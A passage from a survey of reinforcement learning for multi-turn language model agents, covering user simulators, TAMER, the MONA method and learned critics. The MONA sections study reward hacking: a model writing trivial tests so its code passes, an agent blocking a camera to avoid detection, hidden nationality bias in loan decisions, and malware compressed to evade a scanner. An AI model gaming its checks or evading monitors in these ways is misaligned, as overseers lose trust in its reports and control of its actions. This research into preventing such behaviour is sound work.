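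Testing only with the role-playing simulator would have hidden this failure. With it acting as the user, both trained assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, far above the untrained model's 68.5. With the simulator based on real users, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. The simulated results for REFUEL and MTPO come from a favourable test, with the same simulated user in training and evaluation. Using a larger language model for role-play did not make it significantly more useful for training. Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and varied personalities helped, but not enough to close the gap. Both kinds of simulator have a fixed goal, so neither can show what happens when an assistant influences what its users want.

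The result for role-play seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which trained with a role-playing user and still did better with people. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, and their reward included a reference solution and a penalty for length, which may have kept the assistant from adapting too closely to the simulator. Suh and colleagues relied only on judges' scores.

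The two studies also asked people for different kinds of judgment. Participants in the CollabLLM study worked with one assistant and rated the finished document. Those in the 2026 study saw two replies side by side at every turn, chose one, and continued from there. People choosing this way can reject a reply that would help only later in the conversation. Lang and colleagues gave this as their reason for comparing whole conversations. The role-play-trained assistant might have done better if participants had judged the final documents, but so might the assistant that won.

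## Optimising one step at a time with far-sighted human approval

Methods that learn from whole conversations reward a message for everything that follows it. A message can therefore get credit just for making the final judgment easier to pass, for example by persuading the user to expect less. Some researchers instead want the foresight to come from people. An overseer rates each action by where it seems likely to lead, and training uses only that rating, regardless of what happens later.

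### Praise without planning

TAMER, one of the early systems for learning from numerical human rewards, already worked this way. A person watches an agent and presses keys to praise or punish its behaviour. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes how TAMER uses these signals. People react with a delay, so TAMER spreads each signal over the actions of the preceding moments. It then fits a model that predicts the person's reward for any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Because the discount factor γ is 0, the Q-value equals the reward, and TAMER needs no Bellman backups.

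Knox, Stone and Breazeal justify optimising one step at a time by arguing that a trainer who evaluates an action has already considered its long-term effects. This is close to reading human preferences as advantages, and it makes adding up future praise unnecessary. Adding it up can also do harm, because people tend to give more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier studies and found that 45 gave more praise than punishment, while one gave equal amounts. Eight trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines in a game of Tetris still gave more praise than punishment.

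A small loop shows the problem. Suppose a robot stands one square from its goal, and reaching the goal ends the session. The trainer gives +1 for every move towards the goal and nothing for a move away from it. Entering the goal earns 1. Stepping back and then forward again earns 0 and then 1, and the robot can repeat this forever, for a return of

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99 this comes to about 49.7, so a robot that maximises its return never enters the goal. It would enter only if γ were below about 0.62. To make it enter at γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to reward the last move about 50 times as much as an ordinary one, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough. Punishing each step back with −1 would also break the loop, but the trainer would have to balance praise and punishment in every loop the robot could find.

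Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits". They recruited people online to guide a simulated robot through a maze of 30 squares, with a different γ for each group. In 35 of 42 cases, the trainer's rewards created at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who punished more than they praised, half created one. The robots reached the goal less reliably as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Knox and Stone also analysed reward models from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. A chatbot that users tend to praise could similarly learn to keep a conversation going after the user has what they need.

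Knox and Stone tested another remedy besides short-sightedness. They returned the robot to the start each time it reached the goal, without ending the session, so reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise. Far-sighted robots then learned the task about as well as short-sighted ones. After training, the researchers blocked the shortest route. Of the 19 robots that had learned the task at γ = 0.99, nine found another way to the goal. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values. Unlike the short-sighted robots, some of the far-sighted ones had learned where their route led. However, the remedy worked much less well when the algorithm mostly updated the values of squares near the robot, as algorithms for larger problems usually have to do.

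### From approval to a training objective

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the one-step rule a different purpose in 2014. His "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each action after long thought, and takes the one with the highest estimate. In chess, such an agent would play the moves its overseer considers good and miss better ones that the overseer can't appreciate. It also has no reason to take an action whose only merit is a consequence the overseer does not foresee.

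Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return only through at least two steps together. An example is disabling a monitor so that a later action goes unnoticed, whereas flattering a user in one reply is single-step reward hacking.

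Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. This fails when they do not understand what the agent is doing. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a move that wins must be good even if nobody understands it. When the reward is imperfect, a high-scoring strategy that the overseer does not understand could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may have no way to tell which.

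Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where V is learned from later rewards. MONA instead maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The estimate can come from a hand-written rule, individual ratings, a model of those ratings or even a research project, but it must not depend on the action's actual consequences.

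For a chatbot, MONA is close to ordinary RLHF with raters who look ahead, since RLHF on single messages already has a horizon of one step. MONA differs more from the current practice of rewarding all of an agent's many tool calls for the final result.

The agent's performance depends on the overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The second case resembles the single-step learning that Snell and colleagues compared with ILQL, which also improves once on an existing policy. MONA uses a person's prediction to estimate value, whereas single-step learning uses recorded outcomes.

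### Which future states the agent has an incentive to control

The safety argument rests on a theorem about incentives. Farquhar and colleagues draw each form of training as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control a state or reward if arrows lead from its action, through that state or reward, to a reward that counts for the action. Controlling it could then raise the score that training maximises.

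In ordinary training, the action at step i affects the state at that step and, through it, all later states and rewards. All of those rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control everything from step i to the end. Under MONA, only the two rewards at step i, r_I and r_A, count, so the agent has an incentive to control those rewards and the state at that step, but no later state or reward. If disabling a monitor increases reward only three steps later, training gives the agent no credit for disabling it, even if the agent could work out the plan.

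The theorem does not rule out manipulation of the approval itself, because an agent still gains if it can convince the overseer that a bad action will turn out well. It also does not rule out multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent can set one up by accident, if the first step also looks good on its own, or because of a habit it acquired before this training. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans.

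### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In their main experiment with a language model, the model helps to define its own reward. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, first writes ten tests for a programming problem. A fixed copy of the same model rates each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests cover. This rating serves as the approval for the first step. The model being trained then writes the program. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

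Both methods used the same rewards, but MONA reinforced each step only for its own reward, while ordinary training also reinforced the tests according to how well the program later scored. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten copies with each method. On average, ordinary training achieved higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on held-out tests that the model had not written.

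One problem asked for a function that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using the list from 1 to 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's program called Python's sorting function. Leaving out the sorting made the program eight characters shorter, which was worth 0.016 points, and the tests could not detect the difference. Later in training, the ordinarily trained model's program returned a constant. This model's tests had been narrower than the MONA model's even before the training curves showed any hacking. For a problem about capitalising letters in each word of a text, it tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model included whole sentences.

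One objection to this result is that trivial tests are valid and correct, so MONA should reward them as much as thorough ones. When Filan (2025) raised this with David Lindner, who led the coding experiment, Lindner replied that training would still not push the model towards trivial tests. But he also suspected that the rater slightly favoured comprehensive tests despite its instructions. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner considers such an imperfect rater a reasonable stand-in for a person, who would find ten identical tests odd without knowing what was wrong with them.

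The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than its result first suggests. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing a hack, but the model may still prepare one if the overseer is indifferent and the model already tends to choose the trivial option. It helps a great deal if the first step of the hack looks slightly worse to the overseer than an honest step, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the plan.

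The starting point was also artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues instructed the model to act as a bad programmer. It already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They believe the instruction affected how the model explored. They report that without it, ordinary training still led to the hack and MONA still did not, but the model learned nothing new from MONA.

Ordinary training doesn't always find a hack that would increase reward. In an auction game that the researchers left out of their main results, two agents could have earned more by letting each other win at low prices. Both agents tried this during ordinary training but settled on honest bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training set-up.

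### Blocking the camera

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, does not use a language model. An agent on a grid of 16 squares earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to deliver only one of the two boxes. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can deliver both boxes undetected. The second box earns 1 point, and a game lasts at most 50 moves, which lose at most 0.5 points in total, so an agent that can plan far enough ahead always scores more by blocking the camera.

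Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent by value iteration, which applies Bellman backups to every state in turn. Each round of backups extends the agent's optimisation horizon by one step. To simulate approval, they calculated the value of each state for an agent that behaves as intended. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often.

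They also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking began only at longer horizons. Developers of real systems could not choose a safe horizon this way, because they would not know how long the shortest hack is.

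MONA might have worked only by steering exploration away from the hack. To check this, the researchers took a neural network that already blocked the camera every time and trained it with MONA and PPO. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained network needed. This supports the theorem's explanation that MONA works because training no longer rewards the hack.

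The simulated overseer's approval came from an agent that already behaved correctly, which was a large advantage. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace it with a learned overseer. He first confirmed the published figures using the released data from the original PPO runs, without repeating the training. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, compared with 0% and 99.9% under MONA. He then trained two small classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

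With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent did not hack, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and he ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. As Heath acknowledges, longer training could improve performance or bring the hacking back. His experiment mainly shows how much the original's success depended on an overseer with access to the right answer.

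### When approval depends on outcomes

In a third experiment, a language model given ordinary training learned to let applicants' nationality secretly influence its loan decisions, while one trained with MONA did not. The problem came back when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on outcomes, letting a frozen model finish each case after the agent's first step and using the resulting score as approval. The frozen model could not learn to cooperate, but the agent learned to influence it through that first step.

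If the approval depends on what happens after the action, the causal diagram again has a path from the action through later states to a reward the agent optimises. This gives the agent an incentive to shape those states, including in ways the overseer would reject if they understood them. Limiting the optimisation to one step does not remove the incentive, because the reward for that step already includes the result of the whole plan.

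Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is to ask whether an action would help the overseer complete the task personally. This is restrictive, because people can often judge a plan that they could not devise or carry out. They expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without observing the outcome. A prediction market might forecast better, but its traders could foresee a successful hack and raise the approval without telling anyone why. Simulating the outcome removes most of the protection, and using the real outcome turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

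This ranking conflicts with much of the work on conversations. CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating the next few turns, which gives the assistant an incentive to influence the simulated user. The same objection applies to hindsight feedback, in which raters see what followed before they judge. Both approaches use information about outcomes to correct people's poor forecasts. MONA deliberately excludes that information, which leaves the forecasts uncorrected. The better choice depends on whether the overseer's mistakes or the agent's influence on outcomes would do more damage.

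### The price of human foresight

If the rater in the clarifying-question example underestimates how often users reply helpfully, they will approve the direct answer even though asking is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover this mistake from experience, but MONA can't. Developers could show the rater statistics about real users, but each correction makes the approval depend slightly more on outcomes.

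Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. An agent trained with MONA will not learn harmful strategies that people fail to understand, but it will also miss excellent ones, such as AlphaGo's move. They argue that it can still surpass human performance, because people can recognise good actions that they would not have thought of. Almost by definition, however, it earns less measured reward than an agent trained to maximise that reward over the whole task.

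MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the coding experiment, a program could hard-code the answer to each expected test input, which the length penalty was meant to discourage. Lindner argues that this weakness is acceptable because a single step offers fewer ways to deceive an overseer than ten steps do. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate, which may be possible for a chat message but not for a tool call that runs a long program.

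In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They considered the risks limited and recommended better monitoring first. This advice holds only as long as developers can detect reward hacking and correct it before it does serious harm. The researchers also warn against using a monitor as a training signal. Suppose an agent meant to earn money starts sending malware, and a scanner catches it. If ordinary training then penalises whatever the scanner detects, the agent may learn to compress the malware so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from compressing the malware unless the overseer sees some reason to approve of it.

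In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a more basic doubt about myopic training. An overseer who judges an action by its future consequences has to predict them, and an agent can exploit that prediction too. In an example Filan takes from Ngo, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer expects the finished book to sell well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Training then rewards the first step of a long-term plan, even though the optimisation covers only one step. Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking, since predicting what an overseer will approve may require planning.

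The theorem is compatible with this objection, because the agent still has an incentive to control the approval. Defenders of approval training reply that small mistakes in a reward can let extreme behaviour earn a high reward, whereas small mistakes in a person's judgment rarely make that person approve of a catastrophic action. The two sides disagree about how human judgment fails. Ordinary training can reinforce a bad plan that the overseer merely overlooks, whereas under MONA the overseer has to actively prefer the plan's first step. This helps when the step looks strange, as blocking a camera does, but it helps little when the agent understands its overseer well enough to make the step look attractive.

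### Measuring the cost on longer tasks

None of these experiments measures how much performance MONA loses when surprising strategies are useful. In the coding problems, the honest solution was also the best one, and in the gridworld, the overseer already knew the ideal behaviour. A better test needs long tasks in which an agent could find strategies its overseers would not have predicted, and a reliable measure of success that is not used in training.

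Fixing bugs in large software projects would be a suitable task because each fix takes about 50 steps and hidden tests can check whether it works. Researchers could train copies of one model with the same approval and the same amount of compute, varying only the horizon, from one step to the whole task. They should include intermediate horizons because performance need not rise steadily as the horizon lengthens. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

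Each horizon would need two versions of the task reward. In the first, the reward would come from a separate set of sound tests that the agent can't see or change. The agent would have little to exploit, so the lead of full-horizon training over MONA would measure how much performance is lost by relying on human foresight. In the second, the agent could edit some of the tests that determine its reward, and results on the hidden tests would show how much MONA's protection helps. If about half of the repairs succeed, each model would need about 800 test tasks for a difference of five percentage points to be twice its standard error. Each setting would also need several training runs, because results vary between runs.

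Approval would be the most expensive part. A hundred thousand training attempts of 50 steps each would require five million judgments. People could rate only a sample, and a network would have to learn from their ratings. Heath lost most of the performance at this stage. The experiment should therefore include both novice and expert programmers as overseers. If the gap to full-horizon training shrinks with expertise, better overseers could recover some of the lost performance. To test Ngo's objection, other experts could review highly approved steps after the tasks end, without passing their findings back into training. If approval kept rising while these experts found a growing share of those steps harmful, the agent would be learning to impress its overseers.

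## Whether a learned value function is worth its cost in a language model

Any method that rewards a message for later events needs an estimate of how the rest of the interaction will go. A learned value function, or critic, learns to predict this from many interactions. The alternative is to run several attempts and average their outcomes, as GRPO does. In principle, a critic can assign credit to each message separately and learn from previously recorded interactions. But it requires training and memory, and its errors can make the policy worse.

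Whether a critic is better than averaging extra attempts depends on how accurate critics are in practice and how much compute an extra attempt takes. If a task succeeds half the time, the average of n attempts has a standard error of 0.5/√n. A critic that is typically off by 0.05 is therefore about as accurate as the average of 100 attempts from the same point, while one that is off by 0.2 is only as accurate as the average of about six.

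### Guessing games, mazes and car sales

Many of the comparisons use tasks from *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a collection built to test reinforcement learning over several turns. Five tasks are text versions of games, such as mazes and chess. The other three are dialogues: Twenty Questions, guessing a person's home city, and the Car Dealer task that Lang and colleagues later used. Each task comes with recordings and a simulator. In the dialogues, language models play the other person, and a fixed rule computes the reward.

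The benchmark tests separately whether to train a critic and whether to train it with Bellman backups. One method, called Monte Carlo returns, trains a model to predict the remaining reward at each token of a recorded game. Like the single-step learning in the ILQL experiments, it learns values without backups. Abdulhai and colleagues compared it with ILQL, using versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters. They scaled the scores so that the average recording gets 50 and the best possible result gets 100.

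| Task | Imitation of the best recordings | Monte Carlo returns | ILQL | PPO, with new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Text navigation | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
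| Car Dealer | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

Learned values did better than imitation on most tasks, but backups helped mainly in mazes and navigation, where the same position appears in many recordings and an algorithm can combine parts of different routes. The simpler Monte Carlo method did better on all three dialogue tasks, and in Car Dealer, ILQL scored below the average recording. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training with backups may be harder to scale to complex language.

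GPT-4, with no training on these tasks, scored 95.7 on Twenty Questions and 92.3 on Guess My City, better than every trained model. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to the simulators, whose original training data came from the related GPT-3.5. A high score on these tasks can come from general knowledge as well as planning.

### A critic for messages above a policy for tokens

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of long token sequences by separating the time scale of messages from that of tokens. Its critic estimates one value per message and backs values up from message to message. The policy writes each message token by token and receives the critic's estimate of the message's advantage when the message ends. Token-level training works like ordinary RLHF, except that an estimate covering the rest of the interaction replaces the reward model's score.

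The critic learns from two losses:

Q loss = ( Q(s, a) − r − γ V(s′) )²

V loss = ( V(s) − Q(s, a_new) )²

In the first, a is a recorded message, possibly from a much older policy. In the second, a_new is a message that the current policy has just written for the same state. V therefore describes the current policy even when the recorded messages came from an older one. This lets the algorithm keep using old data, whereas PPO discards its data after each round.

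The main experiments used a GPT-2 policy of about 100 million parameters and a critic based on RoBERTa, another small language model. On Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 games to raise the average return just above −17, while PPO needed more than 100,000. The claim that ArCHer is 100 times as efficient is based on this comparison. A return of −17 is a low target, since plain imitation scored −16.8 in a separate experiment with fixed recordings. But ArCHer also did better than the other methods on the four hardest of the five tasks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, its GPT-2 policy outperformed prompted versions of GPT-3.5.

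The margins were smaller with fixed recordings. The best version of ArCHer scored −14.1 on Twenty Questions, compared with −15.4 for imitating the best games. A version whose critic estimated average behaviour, without favouring the best messages, scored −14.5, so most of the gain again did not depend on approximating the optimal policy. A third version trained the policy against the critic without constraint and scored −20, the lowest possible return. Without new games to correct it, the policy had moved to messages whose values the critic could not estimate.

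Zhou and colleagues also derived bounds on the error in the estimated advantages. In the worst case, the bound for a token-level critic is γ√L times as large as for a message-level critic, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a message. For L = 64 and γ = 0.95, that is 7.6 times as large. On one of their tasks, token-level ILQL took more than ten days to converge, while filtered imitation took less than one. They tested a larger policy, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, only on an easy version of Twenty Questions with ten possible words, where it learned faster than GPT-2. A program or a simulated player supplied all the rewards.

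### Storing values in the model's probabilities

ArCHer and ILQL add randomly initialized output layers to a language model. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) suspected that this wastes what the model has already learned about which words are likely. They wanted the model's own probabilities to represent values, so that training could continue from the original model with almost the same loss function as ordinary supervised training.

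Supervised training raises the log-probability of each recorded token by the same weight, so the model ends up copying how often each token occurs. Q-SFT instead uses the weight

target = r + γ · max( p(a′ | s′) / π_data(a′ | s′) )

where p is the model in training and π_data is a second copy that imitates the recordings. Training spreads the remaining weight, 1 − target, evenly over all other tokens. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the vocabulary is large, p(a | s) settles near π_data(a | s) × Q(s, a). Dividing by π_data inside the maximum recovers the Q-value, so this is a Bellman backup in the form of supervised learning.

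In the clarifying-question example, suppose 30% of the recorded chatbots ask first, and the first token reveals whether a chatbot is asking or answering. The probability of asking then settles at 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.234, and the probability of answering settles at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The remaining 0.416 goes to tens of thousands of other tokens. Dividing the probabilities of asking and answering by 0.3 and 0.7 respectively recovers 0.78 and 0.5.

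To generate text, however, Q-SFT multiplies π_data by e^(w·p), using p without the division. At w = 4, this lowers the probability of asking from 30% to 21%, while using the actual Q-values would raise it to 57%. Hong and colleagues prove that p never exceeds the true Q-value for any token with a non-negligible value. This keeps the policy from overrating tokens with little data, but it can also make the policy underrate a good move that the recorded chatbots seldom made.

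The Q-SFT language experiments used GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters). On Twenty Questions, Q-SFT scored −13.1, ahead of ILQL (−14.2) and supervised training (−17.3). On Wordle, ILQL was slightly ahead, at −2.08 against −2.11. On WebShop, Q-SFT scored 0.63, ahead of ArCHer trained on recordings (0.57) and supervised training (0.55). With a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT led ILQL by a large margin on versions of GPT-2 two and five times as large as GPT-2 medium. One would expect this if Q-SFT preserves more of the original model's knowledge.

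They also trained a model that sees images on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. ILQL beat supervised training on only one of the six kinds of task, succeeding on 2% of tests against 0%, while Q-SFT beat it on all six. Some of these leads are small, such as 39% against 38%, and with 100 tests per method, each success rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The comparison also leaves out Monte Carlo returns, which had beaten ILQL on Twenty Questions in LMRL-Gym. Programs and simulators again supplied the rewards.

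### Judging taps on a phone screen

*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moved to a more realistic problem, controlling an Android phone from screenshots. Each action is a command, such as tapping at given coordinates or typing text, and pop-ups and half-loaded pages make its result uncertain. The reward is based on Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgment, after each step, of whether the agent has completed the task.

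Running backups through a vision-language model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Bai and colleagues instead freeze the model and train a small Q-network on its internal features. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, could originally describe a screen but often failed to predict whether a tap would open a new page. A Q-network trained on such features may assign every tap on a screen the same value. Bai and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model before freezing it, so that it recognises the features that change from one screenshot to the next.

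Once the Q-network is trained, the policy proposes several actions for each recorded screen and learns to imitate the one with the highest Q, without using a phone. A critic that estimates only V cannot rank these proposals, because V gives no value for actions that nobody tried. On tasks from the public benchmark Android in the Wild, Digi-Q outperformed the best earlier method for learning from recordings by 21.2% in relative terms. Imitating the best of several proposals did about 20% better than the policy-gradient update that ArCHer uses.

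### Ranking steps little better than chance

The strongest evidence against critics comes from mathematics, where researchers can check a critic's predictions. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition problems, using a program to compare each final answer with the correct one. To find the true value of an unfinished solution, they had the model complete it many times and counted the successes. PPO's critic often predicted this value wrongly, and it ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance.

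This could explain why methods without a critic perform so well. The group average in GRPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out estimates only the value of the starting state, but if PPO's critic can't distinguish good steps from bad ones, replacing it with this average loses little.

Kazemnejad and colleagues did not conclude that credit for single steps is useless. VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO but replaces the critic with sampling. From each intermediate step, the current policy writes K continuations, and their average reward becomes the value of that step:

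V(s) ≈ ( R₁ + … + R_K ) / K

Instead of training a critic, VinePPO estimates the value V of a partial solution by sampling K completions from it and averaging their rewards. The advantage of a step is the resulting rise in V. These estimates are noisy when K is small, but they are unbiased, so the noise averages out over many updates, whereas a critic's bias does not. VinePPO outperformed PPO and other methods without a critic, and reached their best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, although each training iteration took longer. At the same training accuracy, it was also more accurate on new problems.

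Sampling is easy here because the model writes the whole solution itself. The algorithm can return to any point by giving the model the text up to there. In a ten-turn conversation, sampling eight continuations after every turn would require 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 additional turns, each with a user's reply. People can't supply these replies, so the method would need a simulated user, with the weaknesses that Suh and colleagues measured. The results also don't show that critics fail across multiple messages, because each of these problems has a single response.

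### How small errors add up

Bellman backups have a problem of their own, because each estimate becomes the target for the one before it. Take a ten-turn conversation with a final rating of 0.6 and no reward before that. Suppose the critic always ends up 0.02 above its target. Its estimate for the last turn is 0.62, which becomes the target for the ninth turn, where the estimate is 0.64. At the first turn, the estimate has reached 0.80. For H backups with an error of ε each, the total is

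ε (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1)) = ε (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)

or H·ε if γ = 1. Over 1,000 tokens, an error of only 0.001 per token adds up to a whole point. Independent errors in both directions partly cancel, and ten of them with a typical size of 0.02 come to about 0.06. Errors in learned values often lean upwards, however, because backups select the highest estimates.

This error grows with the number of turns that remain, so it can change which action has the highest estimate. An error that was the same for every action would be harmless. Suppose answering a clear request at once takes one turn and is worth 0.9, while a longer route takes seven turns and is worth 0.8. If the value function overestimates by 0.02 per turn, the estimates are 0.92 and 0.94, so the chatbot learns to take the longer route.

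*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) identifies this accumulation as a likely reason why value learning benefits less from scale than next-token prediction, whose targets don't come from the model's own estimates. The paper compares standard Q-learning with a version that backs up over several steps at once. Standard Q-learning produced larger errors in its Q-values, and missing data can't explain the difference because the data covered the possible situations evenly. The experiment didn't involve a language model, but the arithmetic is the same.

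Longer backups chain fewer estimates together. Two backups of five turns each would bring the first estimate in the ten-turn conversation to 0.64 instead of 0.80. But each backup then includes whatever the recorded chatbot did in those five turns. If recorded chatbots asked good questions but ignored the replies, ending at 0.4 on average, a longer backup would value the question at 0.4, less than a direct answer, even though a policy that used the replies would get 0.78. Cutting interactions into short segments causes a different problem. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data and no randomness.

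*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps one-step backups and uses longer stretches of recorded actions only as a check. An optimal policy must do at least as well as one that follows the recorded actions for a while and then acts optimally, so if the rewards in a stretch plus the estimated value at its end exceed the estimate at its start, a penalty raises the earlier estimate. A second penalty lowers later estimates if they imply that the recorded actions beat the best earlier choice. Both penalties use numbers that Q-learning has already computed, so training takes hardly any longer.

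In tests on simulated robots, this approach did better than both one-step and longer backups. On the longest task in the OGBench benchmark, it worked well with stretches of 64 steps, while ordinary backups got worse as they grew longer. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) reports even better results with a method that avoids the bias from poor recorded actions. Both sets of experiments use robot-control benchmarks with programmed rewards.

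Conversations would be a harder test, because the inequality holds only on average and a user's reply depends partly on chance. In the earlier example of an unlucky question, asking ends at 0.6 with probability 0.8 and at 0 otherwise, so it is worth 0.48, less than the 0.5 for answering directly. A conversation that ends at 0.6 triggers the upward penalty, but one that ends at 0 triggers no downward penalty. With the default weights, the estimate for asking settles at about 0.53, so the chatbot wrongly learns to ask. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that chance causes this kind of bias.

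### Smaller critics and credit at two scales

Other work from 2026 returns to language models and makes the critic cheaper. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, give one critic two output heads, one for the value before each message and one for the value before each token. The two resulting advantages are combined as

A = A_turn + α · ( A_token − average of A_token over the message )

Suppose a message has a turn-level advantage of 0.2 and three tokens with token-level advantages of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The token-level advantages average 0.1, so at α = 1 the tokens receive 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. These values still average 0.2, the turn-level advantage, so the token-level estimates only change how credit is distributed within the message.

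VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this small critic led to higher success rates than the full-size one and cut the time spent on the critic by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. This weakens the objection that a critic must be about as large as the policy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA succeeded in 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks, 76.0% of WebShop tasks and 52.2% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. It outperformed the other methods, including GRPO, on all three.

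The reported margins are less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times, but only once on ScienceWorld, so the error bars don't show how much results would vary between training runs. They also varied α from 0.25 to 3 across benchmarks. The simulated environments supplied the rewards.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, arrived at nearly the same formula after examining a search agent's critic. Across 2,048 interactions with 16,323 turns, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates within an interaction. They therefore pass credit from turn to turn and use the token estimates only for small corrections. They report consistent gains over other methods on search, tool use and automation, using models of 4 and 30 billion parameters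 and a single task reward at the end of each interaction.

The 89.5% figure describes the critic's predictions, which may differ from the true values. The critic may give similar estimates throughout a message because individual tokens rarely matter, or because it can't tell good tokens from bad ones, like the critic in the VinePPO study. Either explanation is a reason to assign most of the credit by turn.

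*ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained critic with a Monte Carlo critic, which has a simple program play random moves from the current position many times and averages the results. The 4-billion-parameter language model would be too slow for this. It takes 3 to 6 seconds to choose each move, so a single value estimate from 100 ten-move continuations, played one after another, would take 50 to 100 minutes. The random program is fast enough to run many times, but it measures how well random play would do, which is only a rough guide to how well the model would do.

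The trained model outperformed all the open models in the comparison and came close to the best closed ones on games such as 2048 and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. How much the critic contributed is unclear, because the model had first learned from examples based on a search through possible moves. The rewards came from the games. The shortcut also has no obvious equivalent in conversation, since it is hard to tell from random messages where a dialogue is heading.

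### Choosing the next message at run time

A value estimate can also guide the choice of action without further training, much as CHAI used its Q-network to choose among candidate messages. The user never sees the rejected candidates, so this procedure, unlike VinePPO, does not need to return to an earlier point. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 work by Zainullina and colleagues that used a trained critic this way, and ask whether an ordinary language model could make the choice instead.

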